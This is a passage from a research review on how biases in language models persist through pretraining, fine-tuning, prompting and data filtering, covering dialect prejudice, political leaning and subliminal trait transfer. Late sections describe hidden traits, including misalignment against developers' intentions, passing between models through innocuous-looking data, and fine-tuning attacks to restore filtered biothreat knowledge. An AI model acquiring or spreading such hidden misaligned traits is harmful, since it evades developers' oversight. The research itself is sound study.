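Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) made the most direct comparison of old and new data in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They used LoRA to fine-tune two language models, OLMo and T5, each on its own set of instructions and on the other model's set. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as accepting a bad argument because its conclusion sounds true. With their original instructions, the two models had opposite tendencies on some of these tests. After the swap, most versions kept the tendency of their pretrained model.

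Across all 32 biases, grouping the models by pretraining fitted the results better than grouping them by instructions. On a scale from 0 (no clear groups) to 1 (perfectly separate groups), pretraining scored 0.10 and instructions scored 0.03. Pretraining was therefore the stronger influence, but its score is still low, so it is far from a complete explanation. The same pattern appeared in versions of two other models that developers had fine-tuned without LoRA, so the parameters that LoRA freezes were not the only reason for it.

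OLMo and T5 also differ in design, so "pretraining" here covers design as well as data. Most of the 32 biases are errors of reasoning, not prejudices, and the fine-tuning instructions weren't written to correct them. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning leaves many old tendencies in place, but it doesn't test a targeted attempt to remove them.

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked stereotypes across more than 780 saved versions of language models. In one OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining. It then stayed roughly level through the later stages, when developers train a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

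The researchers also examined the internal workings of three small models. They scrambled the word that named a group, which reduced the preference for the stereotype. Then they restored the model's internal values at one point and measured how much of the preference returned. Values copied from the original pretrained model restored about as much of it as the fine-tuned model's own values. This is stronger evidence that the stereotype survived fine-tuning than similar test scores are, because it suggests that the fine-tuned model still represents the stereotype in the same way as the pretrained model.

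Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires changes during pretraining, which goes further than their evidence. They studied the standard training developers do after pretraining, not fine-tuning designed to counteract the stereotypes they measured. When they compared 25 pretraining datasets, most changes of data also left the overall pattern of bias similar. They measured which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability, which may not predict how it would rank job applicants.

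### Which conditions favour persistence

A few thousand pictures were sometimes enough to make the choice of pretrained model irrelevant, so Thylstrup and colleagues went too far in claiming that earlier learning will "determine" what a network does on a new task. However, clean new data does not always overwrite that earlier learning.

The evidence is strongest that bias persists when the new data contain no counterexamples to the old association. This happened with the dogs without people, the fence pattern and the word "gay", in both image and text models, even when training could change every layer. Bias also tends to last when there are few new examples or when the old shortcut still helps with the new task. Freezing layers usually limits what new data can correct, but the CLIP models and Jin's mixed results suggest that much depends on which parts can still change.

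The hiring firm would therefore do better to add records of women and men who took career breaks and were suited to the job than to collect thousands more records from an office where nobody has taken a break. Deleting every mention of career breaks could make things worse, because the pretrained model would keep its old association, which could then affect how it rates the next applicant who mentions one.

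The models in these experiments keep associations from their original training data, but not its choice of categories or purposes. An old dataset can still make a hiring model penalise career breaks, while the firm decides what counts as "suited".

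## Stereotypes and partisan leanings in large language models

Many firms only prompt a language model and never fine-tune it. No new training data then overwrites the model's old associations, so any bias should remain unless a well-chosen prompt can suppress it.

### Gender stereotypes before and after prompting

In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple tested this with four models: two sizes of Llama 3, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. They used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. The pronoun can refer to only one of the two people in half of the sentences and to either person in the other half, as in "The mechanic phoned the nurse because she was late."

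The team measured how much more often a model chose each of 40 occupations when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They first checked which occupation the model gave the higher probability as a continuation of the text, then asked it a multiple-choice question, with or without a few sample answers. The correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.94 for every model.

The correlation between a model's biases before and after prompting can be high even if prompting makes them much smaller. Suppose a model's bias towards "he" is +40 points for carpenters, +20 for guards, −20 for cashiers and −40 for nurses, and that prompting changes these figures to +10, +5, −5 and −10. The correlation is 1, although each bias has shrunk by three quarters. Similarly, in the larger Llama model, a plain question cut the average bias from 22 to 10 points, while the correlation was 0.94.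 In Falcon, the average fell only from 29 to 28 points.

Context also made a large difference. When prompted, the smaller Llama model had an average bias of 49 points on the ambiguous sentences and 7 on the unambiguous ones. Unfortunately, choosing between two plausible job applicants is more like the ambiguous case.

These results seem to contradict Steed's experiments with RoBERTa, in which the fine-tuning data explained most of the final bias. But fine-tuning, unlike prompting, introduces new data with its own biases. Sivakumar and colleagues add that earlier studies used older kinds of model and often measured bias differently before and after adaptation, which could hide a real connection.

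The high correlations are also less surprising than they look, because the team tested the same model on the same sentences in two formats. The team makes no causal claim. In a harder test, it compared Mistral and Falcon before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions, which, unlike prompting, changes the parameters. The correlations were still 0.99 and 0.98, and average bias fell from 41 to 34 points in Mistral and from 31 to 29 in Falcon. For some other traits, original and prompted bias correlated less strongly, as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation.

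The team then tried to remove the bias by prompting. The table shows results for the smaller Llama model, with accuracy measured on the unambiguous sentences.

| Prompt | Average bias (points) | Correlation with original bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 27.8 | 0.98 | 94.9% |
| Added debiasing instruction | 25.8 | 0.96 | 94.2% |
| Model first explains possible stereotypes | 29.0 | 0.97 | 94.0% |
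| Neutral placeholders first, then the real words | 5.7 | 0.69 | 90.3% |
| Statement that most people in each job defy the stereotype | 9.3 | −0.47 | 96.0% |
| Statement that all of them do | 18.1 | −0.62 | 87.9% |

The negative correlations mean that the last two prompts tended to reverse the stereotypes. For example, when told that all flutists are men, the model leaned towards the opposite error. Placeholders worked much better, but the old pattern persisted in Mistral and Falcon, where the correlation stayed above 0.9. No prompt worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with stronger reasoning respond better to such prompts, but the evidence is mixed, since placeholders weakened the correlation less in the larger Llama model than in the smaller one.

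### Prejudice that direct questions miss

Chatbot developers usually add a further stage of training in which people rate the model's answers. This has made models much less likely to insult a group when a user asks about it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) looked for prejudice that such ratings might miss.

In a 2024 study, Hofmann and colleagues gave 12 language models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked what the writer was like. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the standard version used "I am" instead. The prompts did not mention race. The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid", and these associations most resembled the stereotypes that white Americans reported in surveys in the 1930s.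 Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard English doesn't explain it.

The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1% of the time. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. No court decides cases this way, so these figures show prejudice in the models but don't measure its effect on real trials.

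Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human ratings, with GPT-3.5, which was. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the ratings of the adjectives the models chose for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The ratings of those chosen for speakers of African American English barely moved, from −1.15 to −1.03. Hofmann and colleagues say that this training exacerbates the gap between open and hidden prejudice. The gap did grow, but only because the open stereotypes improved, as the hidden ones did not change significantly. Larger models, however, showed more hidden prejudice and less open prejudice than smaller ones.

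Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, found a similar gap with a test borrowed from psychology. A model receives a list of words and has to write one of two names, say Ben or Julia, after each. If the list has eight words about work and eight about home, the score is

share of work words given to Ben + share of home words given to Julia − 1

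A model that gives Ben six of the eight work words and Julia seven of the eight home words scores 0.75 + 0.875 − 1 = 0.625. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the model assigned every word according to the stereotype. The researchers tested eight models on 21 stereotypes, and most of those that passed direct tests of bias still made stereotyped associations. But the test forces the model to choose between two names, so a weak association can produce a high score.

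Later studies have mostly confirmed these results. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used the word test on seven models, including versions of GPT-4o and Grok 3. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most cases they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the test with models that work through a problem before answering, and reported that reasoning reduces some of the biases.

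*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) is the largest retest of dialect prejudice. Between January and March 2026, Törnberg asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about matched texts. The texts differed only in a person's name in one experiment and only in dialect in the other.

| Answer "yes" to | Black names compared with white names | African American English compared with standard English |
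|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3 points | −31 points |
| Self-disciplined | −6 points | −15 points |
| Professional in tone | Not reported | −77 points |

All 19 models rated Black-sounding names as slightly more hireable, the opposite of what experiments with human employers have found, but they all rated the dialect as less hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to notice. An auditor can easily spot a lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily", but may not think to vary the grammar. That explanation fits the results, though Törnberg did not compare models with and without the supposed correction. The dialect experiment used only 35 pairs of texts, written to contain many features of the dialect. All 19 models were released before 2026, so newer ones may do better.

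The data may be part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that documents in African American English make up between 0.007% and 0.18% of major training datasets. It also cites evidence that the models developers use to score answers during later training are less accurate on this dialect. If so, the final stage of training would penalise the dialect instead of correcting the prejudice.

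If the hiring firm only swapped names, its test would suggest that the software slightly favours Black applicants. The firm would also have to vary how applicants write. It would need to test the software the same way it will use it, because *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that dialect bias grows when a model is given two texts together.

Törnberg's study also supports the thesis that data and algorithms shape each other. Researchers and companies now use language models to label text as toxic, angry or professional. Another developer may train on those labels, and the first model's prejudice then becomes label bias in a new dataset, even though no biased person labelled the text.

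### How much training text leans left or right?

Partisan leaning differs from racial or gender prejudice because people disagree about whether it is a fault. On political questionnaires, most large models answer left of centre. *The Hidden Bias* (Löhr, Yuan and Färber, 2025) found this in all eight models tested. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models leaned further left than smaller ones from the same developer.

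Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for the source of this leaning in the training data of three model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They took random samples of about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each dataset and had two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with one of the two deciding any ties. The figures here come from the study's 2026 version.

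| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, learning to follow instructions | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
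| DPO mix | OLMo 3, learning which answers people prefer | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

More than 90% of each dataset had no clear political leaning, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The imbalance was greatest in the fine-tuning data, which contained the least political text.

The researchers then compared the data with the models' opinions on eight issues, such as migration and environmental protection. They scored the data by subtracting the number of documents opposing a policy from the number supporting it and dividing by the total of the two. If 80 documents favoured more environmental protection and 20 opposed it, the score would be 0.6. They tested the models with 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They phrased each statement and its instructions in 72 ways and collected 30 answers to each version.

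The average correlation between data and models was 0.88. Before any fine-tuning, it was already above 0.9 for OLMo 3 and 0.88 for Falcon 2. The exception was Pythia, whose correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers. The high correlations before fine-tuning suggest that fine-tuning strengthens a leaning that pretraining has already produced. This seems to conflict with a 2023 finding by Santurkar and co-authors that pretrained models leaned right and moved left only with later training. Pretrained models follow instructions poorly, so their answers to questionnaires are hard to interpret.

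One objection to using language models as judges is that left-leaning models may see left-leaning text as neutral. The researchers tested their method on news articles that people had already classified, and it identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, which is consistent with the objection. That error would make the method understate how much left-leaning text outnumbers right-leaning text. The researchers also did a separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets, and found more left-leaning material in the three datasets where they tried it.

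The correlation is weaker evidence than the imbalance. It is calculated from only eight issues, so Falcon 2's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. Five of the seven comparisons behind the average involve versions of OLMo 3. The four pretraining datasets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon 2's opinions would probably match OLMo 3's data about as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say their results do not establish that changing the data would change the models, which would require an intervention to establish.

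### Training models on partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) carried out such an intervention on two small, older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They continued pretraining each model on one of six collections of similar size, each containing left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or the discussion site Reddit. They first removed hateful material from the collections.

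They measured the effect with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements that gives separate economic and social scores from −10 to 10. Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most of the other changes were in the expected direction but small, and longer training on more partisan text did not push the model to either extreme.

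Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the partisan versions of RoBERTa on identical data to detect hate speech and false political statements. The versions differed only in the partisan text they were trained on, so any difference in results came from that text or from chance. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 out of 100 at detecting hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.0 for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts. For hate speech against white people, the left-leaning version scored slightly lower, at 86.2 compared with 86.9. Versions trained on text from one side of politics were better at detecting falsehoods from the other side's sources.

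This directly demonstrates that a dataset's politics can survive fine-tuning, though the effect can be small. Most of the differences were between one and three points after fine-tuning on tens of thousands of examples, and not all were in the expected direction. For example, the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts was the worst of the four at detecting hate speech against men.

Feng and colleagues propose combining the partisan models instead of building one neutral model. When detecting misinformation, the combination was 90.9% accurate, averaged across true and false statements, compared with 88.6% for the best single partisan model. But groups of models often outperform single ones, so part of the gain may have nothing to do with politics.

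Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, confirmed the main result with a larger model and a different kind of politics. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on Chinese news articles that the government had scripted. For comparison, they trained other versions on either random Chinese web pages or other articles from state-controlled media on the same subjects and dates. They then gave every version the same standard English-language fine-tuning.

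All three kinds of text made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government, but scripted news articles had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 of them, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on random web pages answered yes, while the version trained on scripted articles answered no and referred to a "people's democracy".

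Such text is common in real training data. In CulturaX, a public collection of web text, Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million Chinese documents to state-coordinated news. These made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents overall, but up to 24% of those mentioning certain political leaders or institutions. Most of the matched documents came from outside known government and news sites, so excluding official sources would miss them.

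Commercial models behave as this would predict. Waight and colleagues report that human judges who didn't know which answer was which found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. On its own, that difference could reflect ordinary Chinese opinion or state control. The experiment with Llama makes state control more plausible, because scripted articles had a stronger effect than other news about the same events.

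### Does training for truthfulness make models lean left?

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, used reward models to test whether developers can keep political bias out of a model by training it only on facts. A reward model scores possible answers, and developers use the scores to train a chatbot to prefer the higher-scoring ones. The team trained reward models of three sizes, all based on Pythia, to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets, including science questions and facts from Wikipedia, and removed the little political content they found.

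They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset. The difference was particularly large for labour unions. Right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty. Larger models usually leaned further left.

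One possible explanation is that false statements and right-leaning ones share wording habits, such as using more negatives. To test this, the researchers trained a very simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar leaning on one dataset, which consisted of facts written by language models, but not on the other three.

Another possibility is that the leaning was already in Pythia, which was trained on the Pile. Ceron and colleagues later found 2.55 left-leaning documents in the Pile for every right-leaning one. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) makes this possibility more likely. It found that reward models built on Llama differed consistently in their values from those built on Gemma, even when the researchers trained both kinds on the same data. That study did not measure left-right leaning, so it does not directly confirm Fulay's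 result.

The test statements could also explain the result, because GPT-3.5 wrote them and may have made the left-leaning ones more accurate or more persuasive. The experiment therefore does not establish that the truth leans left, but it does show that removing political content from the final dataset is not enough to produce a politically neutral model. Similarly, removing every mention of gay people from RoBERTa's fine-tuning data left the model's old association in place.

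### Is there a neutral target?

Before correcting a political bias, a developer has to decide what counts as unbiased. This is easiest when a model makes decisions about people. Peters (2022), in *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, imagines hiring software trained on past decisions in Silicon Valley, where conservatives are scarce. The software could learn to mark down conservatives by inferring applicants' politics from their volunteering, earlier jobs or social media. Equally qualified people should get equal scores, a standard no harder to state for politics than for gender.

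Peters thinks that such a bias would nevertheless be harder to find and remove, because social norms against it are weaker. In one American experiment, most participants awarded a scholarship to the student who shared their party, even when the other student had better grades, and party affected their choices more than race did. People who label training data may also favor their own party without anybody objecting. The law is less clear too, and many US states allow private employers to reject applicants for their politics. Most people would accept some discrimination against extremists, but they disagree about who counts as one. Peters gives reasons to expect a problem but, without measurements of real hiring software, does not show how common it is.

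A model's own answers are a harder case, because there is no equivalent of equal scores for equal qualifications. A developer could aim for the midpoint of a questionnaire, but the midpoint depends on who chose the statements. Critics of the Political Compass Test also say that small changes in wording alter the results. A developer could instead try to match public opinion, but would have to choose which country's. A single model's leanings can also vary by language. Löhr and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash gave noticeably more right-wing and authoritarian answers when they gave it the Political Compass Test in French. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* reports that models' assessments of political figures vary with both the language of the question and the region where the developer is based, and that the causes are hard to separate.

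Developers can move a language model's politics to the left or right, so the main obstacle to debiasing it is deciding where to stop. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used text from the US Congress to find a partisan direction inside Llama 3.1 8B, much like the gender direction in word embeddings. The model's position along this direction ranks a random Republican text above a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time, and strengthening or removing this component changes what the model writes. Gurgurov and colleagues used a similar method to shift models' political answers in several languages.

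In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office issued instructions in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The order does not apply to models that companies sell to other customers.

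The word "intentionally" matters because a developer who trains on web text with twice as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones may have intended nothing political. One who rebalances the same text has deliberately changed the model's politics, even if the result is closer to the centre. A rule that treats only the second choice as political commits what Weerts and colleagues call the neutrality fallacy, because it assumes the existing data is neutral. The order's two requirements may also conflict. If Fulay's result holds for larger models, training a model to be more truthful could move it to the left, and a developer would have to correct the leaning without making the model less accurate.

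Ceron and colleagues think real neutrality is impossible, because it would mean giving every opinion an equal chance, including defences of Nazism. They recommend that developers publish what their training data contain, so that users can judge a model's leaning for themselves, rather than train on equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents. Few developers do this. Of the three model families in the study, only OLMo 3 had public data from both pretraining and fine-tuning, and the makers of the most widely used commercial models do not disclose exactly what they trained on.

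## Experiments that filter or replace what language models are trained on

Developers can remove unwanted text before pretraining instead of correcting the model afterward. Testing this is expensive because it requires training a language model from scratch at least twice, with the text and without it. Several groups have done so with models much smaller than the ones companies sell.

### Knowledge that stayed out

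The best evidence that removal can last comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models that anyone can download and retrain. For safety, they tested the models on fairly harmless facts from the same field.

The researchers first had a language model compile a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their stricter filter deleted every document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a second program to keep harmless biology documents in the last phase of pretraining. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On the biology questions, they did no better than guessing when they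 could not compare the possible answers.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 training steps, over ten times longer than training models to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text also quickly undid the suppression, but it did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

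A filtered model could still use the facts when a prompt supplied them, and no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied facts. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not many for a determined attacker, although the right training data may be hard to get. Still, the effect of filtering the first dataset outlasted a deliberate attempt to reverse it. Thylstrup and colleagues argue that old data leave lasting traces, and this result suggests that removing data can too.

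### Why attitudes may be harder to remove

The same method has worked less well against toxic text. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, the models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They hypothesize that a model cannot work out precise facts if it never sees the few documents that contain them, but that a tendency to be rude or to go along with harmful requests requires no precise knowledge. They did not test this hypothesis on stereotypes.

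This probably applies even more strongly to stereotypes. Suppose a collection has 10,000 sentences about nurses, of which 9,000 use "she", and 100 of those 9,000 are insulting. Deleting the insulting sentences lowers the share that use "she" only from 90% to 89.9% (8,900 of 9,900). The association comes from thousands of sentences that nobody would want to delete if they looked at each one individually.

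### What a blocklist deletes

Filters also remove useful text. The makers of C4, the collection of web text described earlier, deleted every page that contained a word from a public list of obscenities. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the collection without this step and found that the step had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents. When they sorted a sample of 100,000 deleted documents into groups, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

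Dodge and colleagues also sorted the documents by dialect, using a program trained on 60 million tweets and census data about where the tweets came from. The list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of the collection. These figures imply that its share was only about 0.11% before filtering, so a better list would have kept many more of these documents, but the dialect would still have been rare. A program trained on tweets may also misjudge the dialect of longer texts.

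The list was more likely to remove words for sexual orientations than words for races or ethnic groups. When Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 deleted documents, 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these deletions were therefore correct, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage and relationships that could have taught a model to use the words normally. The researchers expect models trained on the filtered text to serve minorities worse, but they did not train any to test this.

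Developers could filter individual tokens instead of whole documents, which works better according to a result in *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest on the forum LessWrong. They could also choose which sources to train on. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab". Across C4, 73.2% of these words were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab", and a model built on C4 showed a similar preference. The gap was smaller in articles from *The New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera. The researchers did not establish that the text caused the model's preference, and they doubt that anyone could control many biases at once by selecting sources.

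### Toxic text that made a model easier to correct

Leaving some abusive text in the training data can even help later efforts to correct a model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on the same text from C4, plus text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%, and they trained each version twice.

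They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which means finding a direction for toxicity inside a model, like the partisan direction in Llama, and pushing against it while the model writes. Software scored the toxicity of the models' responses to 3,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Treatment | Trained on clean text | Trained with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
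| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction to avoid toxic content | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 38.86 | 27.45 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic without treatment but less toxic after every treatment. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so rare concepts share directions with others. If the training data contains few insults, the direction for "insulting" may overlap with the one for "informal", and suppressing one also damages the other. More examples give the concept a more distinct direction. Consistent with this, simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from the internal numbers of a model trained with 4chan text.

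Adding 4chan text to the training data helped steered models most at around 10%. Strong steering gave the 4chan model its score of 2.63 but made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, while weak steering made it only slightly worse. Combining 4chan text with steering could be a good choice for a company that controls how people use its model. It is a bad choice for a model that anyone can download, because users can leave out the steering and keep the extra toxicity. The experiment measured only what the models wrote, so it does not show whether they would treat people unequally in a decision.

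### Subliminal learning

A filter can only remove what it recognises. In 2025 Cloud and co-authors found that one model can pass a trait to another through data that contain no sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. It arises in distillation, a common practice in which developers train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The experiment works like this:

1. The researchers give a model a trait, for example by instructing it to be obsessed with cats. This model is the teacher.
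2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982.
3. They filter the answers to remove any reference to the trait.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers.
5. They ask this student about its favourite animal.

The student often shares the teacher's preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example of a student's reply. Cloud and co-authors found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in a smaller open model, but not between models with different starting points.

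A model with two parameters, *p* and *q*, shows why the starting point matters. Both begin at 0. The model's answers about numbers depend on *p* + *q*, and its preference for cats depends on *p* alone. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises *p* to 0.6, which also shifts its number answers from 0 to 0.6. The student starts with both parameters at 0 and learns to match those answers. Since *p* and *q* contribute equally, training raises each to 0.3, and the student ends up with half the teacher's preference for cats. In a model with a different starting point, the parameters that affect number answers may not affect the preference for cats, so training on the same answers would leave that preference unchanged.

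More generally, let *d* be a small change that gives the teacher its trait, and let *g* list how strongly each parameter affects the output. If training minimises squared error, the student's first step is a positive multiple of (*g* · *d*)*g*. The dot product of that step with *d* is a positive multiple of (*g* · *d*)², which is never negative. The first step can therefore move the student towards the teacher but not away from it, whatever the data are about.

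Later work found that a shared start helps a great deal but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models that differed in known ways, such as the random values they started from before pretraining, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait.

| Teacher and student | Students whose preference exceeded every control's | Median rise among those students |
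|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random start, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random start, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different start and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary language. But when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, rather than only the numbers it generated, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.

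Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) concludes that the effect occurs only with low-rank training such as LoRA, but Tang and colleagues also produced it while updating every parameter.

### Is the trait in the data?

Subliminal learning is the best experimental support so far for the constitutive claim that bias is a property of data and model together. Training on the same list of numbers can give one model a strong preference for cats and leave another almost unchanged, so nobody could tell whether the list was biased without knowing which model would learn from it.

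But the numbers do have properties of their own. Tang and colleagues generated new lists at random, copying only how often the teacher used each number. These lists still produced 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. Anyone can count how often a number occurs, but the counts alone don't show that the numbers will give a particular model a preference for cats. The effect comes from an interaction between the numbers and the model, which researchers can describe and vary separately. This is a weaker claim than Barad's idea that neither exists apart from the other.

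It also doesn't make bias impossible to detect in an audit. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the direction in which some of these data push a model's parameters correlates with the teacher's trait. An auditor might therefore detect the trait by examining the data together with the model. The simplest check is to train the student and ask it about cats, but this requires the auditor to think of that question.

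The effect extends beyond harmless traits such as a favourite animal. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites work in which students acquired misalignment, a tendency to act against their developers' intentions. If the hiring firm used a biased model to write practice applications for training a second model of the same family, deleting every gendered word might not stop the second model from acquiring the bias. No experiment described here has tested that case.

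### When clean data make bad data worse

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that diluting bad data with good data can teach a model a behavior it does not learn from the bad data alone. They instructed a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Longer training on the original 5,000 lists did not have this effect.

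Text other than numbers can also carry the trait. In another experiment, the student trained on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asked for a kind of bird and received one of 208 obsolete names from an 1838 book. It then wrote like somebody from the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers to him. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users received bird names still in use raised this to 71.9%.

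Clarke and colleagues suggest that the student has to work out what the trait goes with. In the bad data, the name Michael and the task of listing numbers always occur together. Training then tends to connect German with the task, which is the more prominent feature, and ordinary conversation does not involve that task. The clean lists show the task without German, so only the name is left to explain it. The researchers express this as

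*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*ᴄ))

where *L* is the share of the trait that appears in conversation with Michael, *n*ₚ is the number of bad examples and *n*ᴄ the number of clean ones. The number *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the bad one, from 0 to 1, while *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists changes linked to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 bad examples alone give an *L* of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%, while any number of unrelated ones would leave it at 3%.

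Clean data do not usually make things worse. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment in which subliminal learning almost disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. The reversal requires a marker that appears in the bad examples but not the clean ones. When the researchers removed the names from the number lists, the students never answered in German. These results come from small models and data designed to produce the effect, but real datasets combine sources with different formats and templates, any of which could serve as a marker.

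The remedy may be to add examples that contradict the specific association, as the earlier experiments with photographs and text suggested. Here those would be ordinary lists written for Michael. Similarly, a hiring firm with one biased branch would need accurate records from that branch, because with good records only from the others, a model might learn to be biased only there. An audit that left out the branch would then miss this bias.

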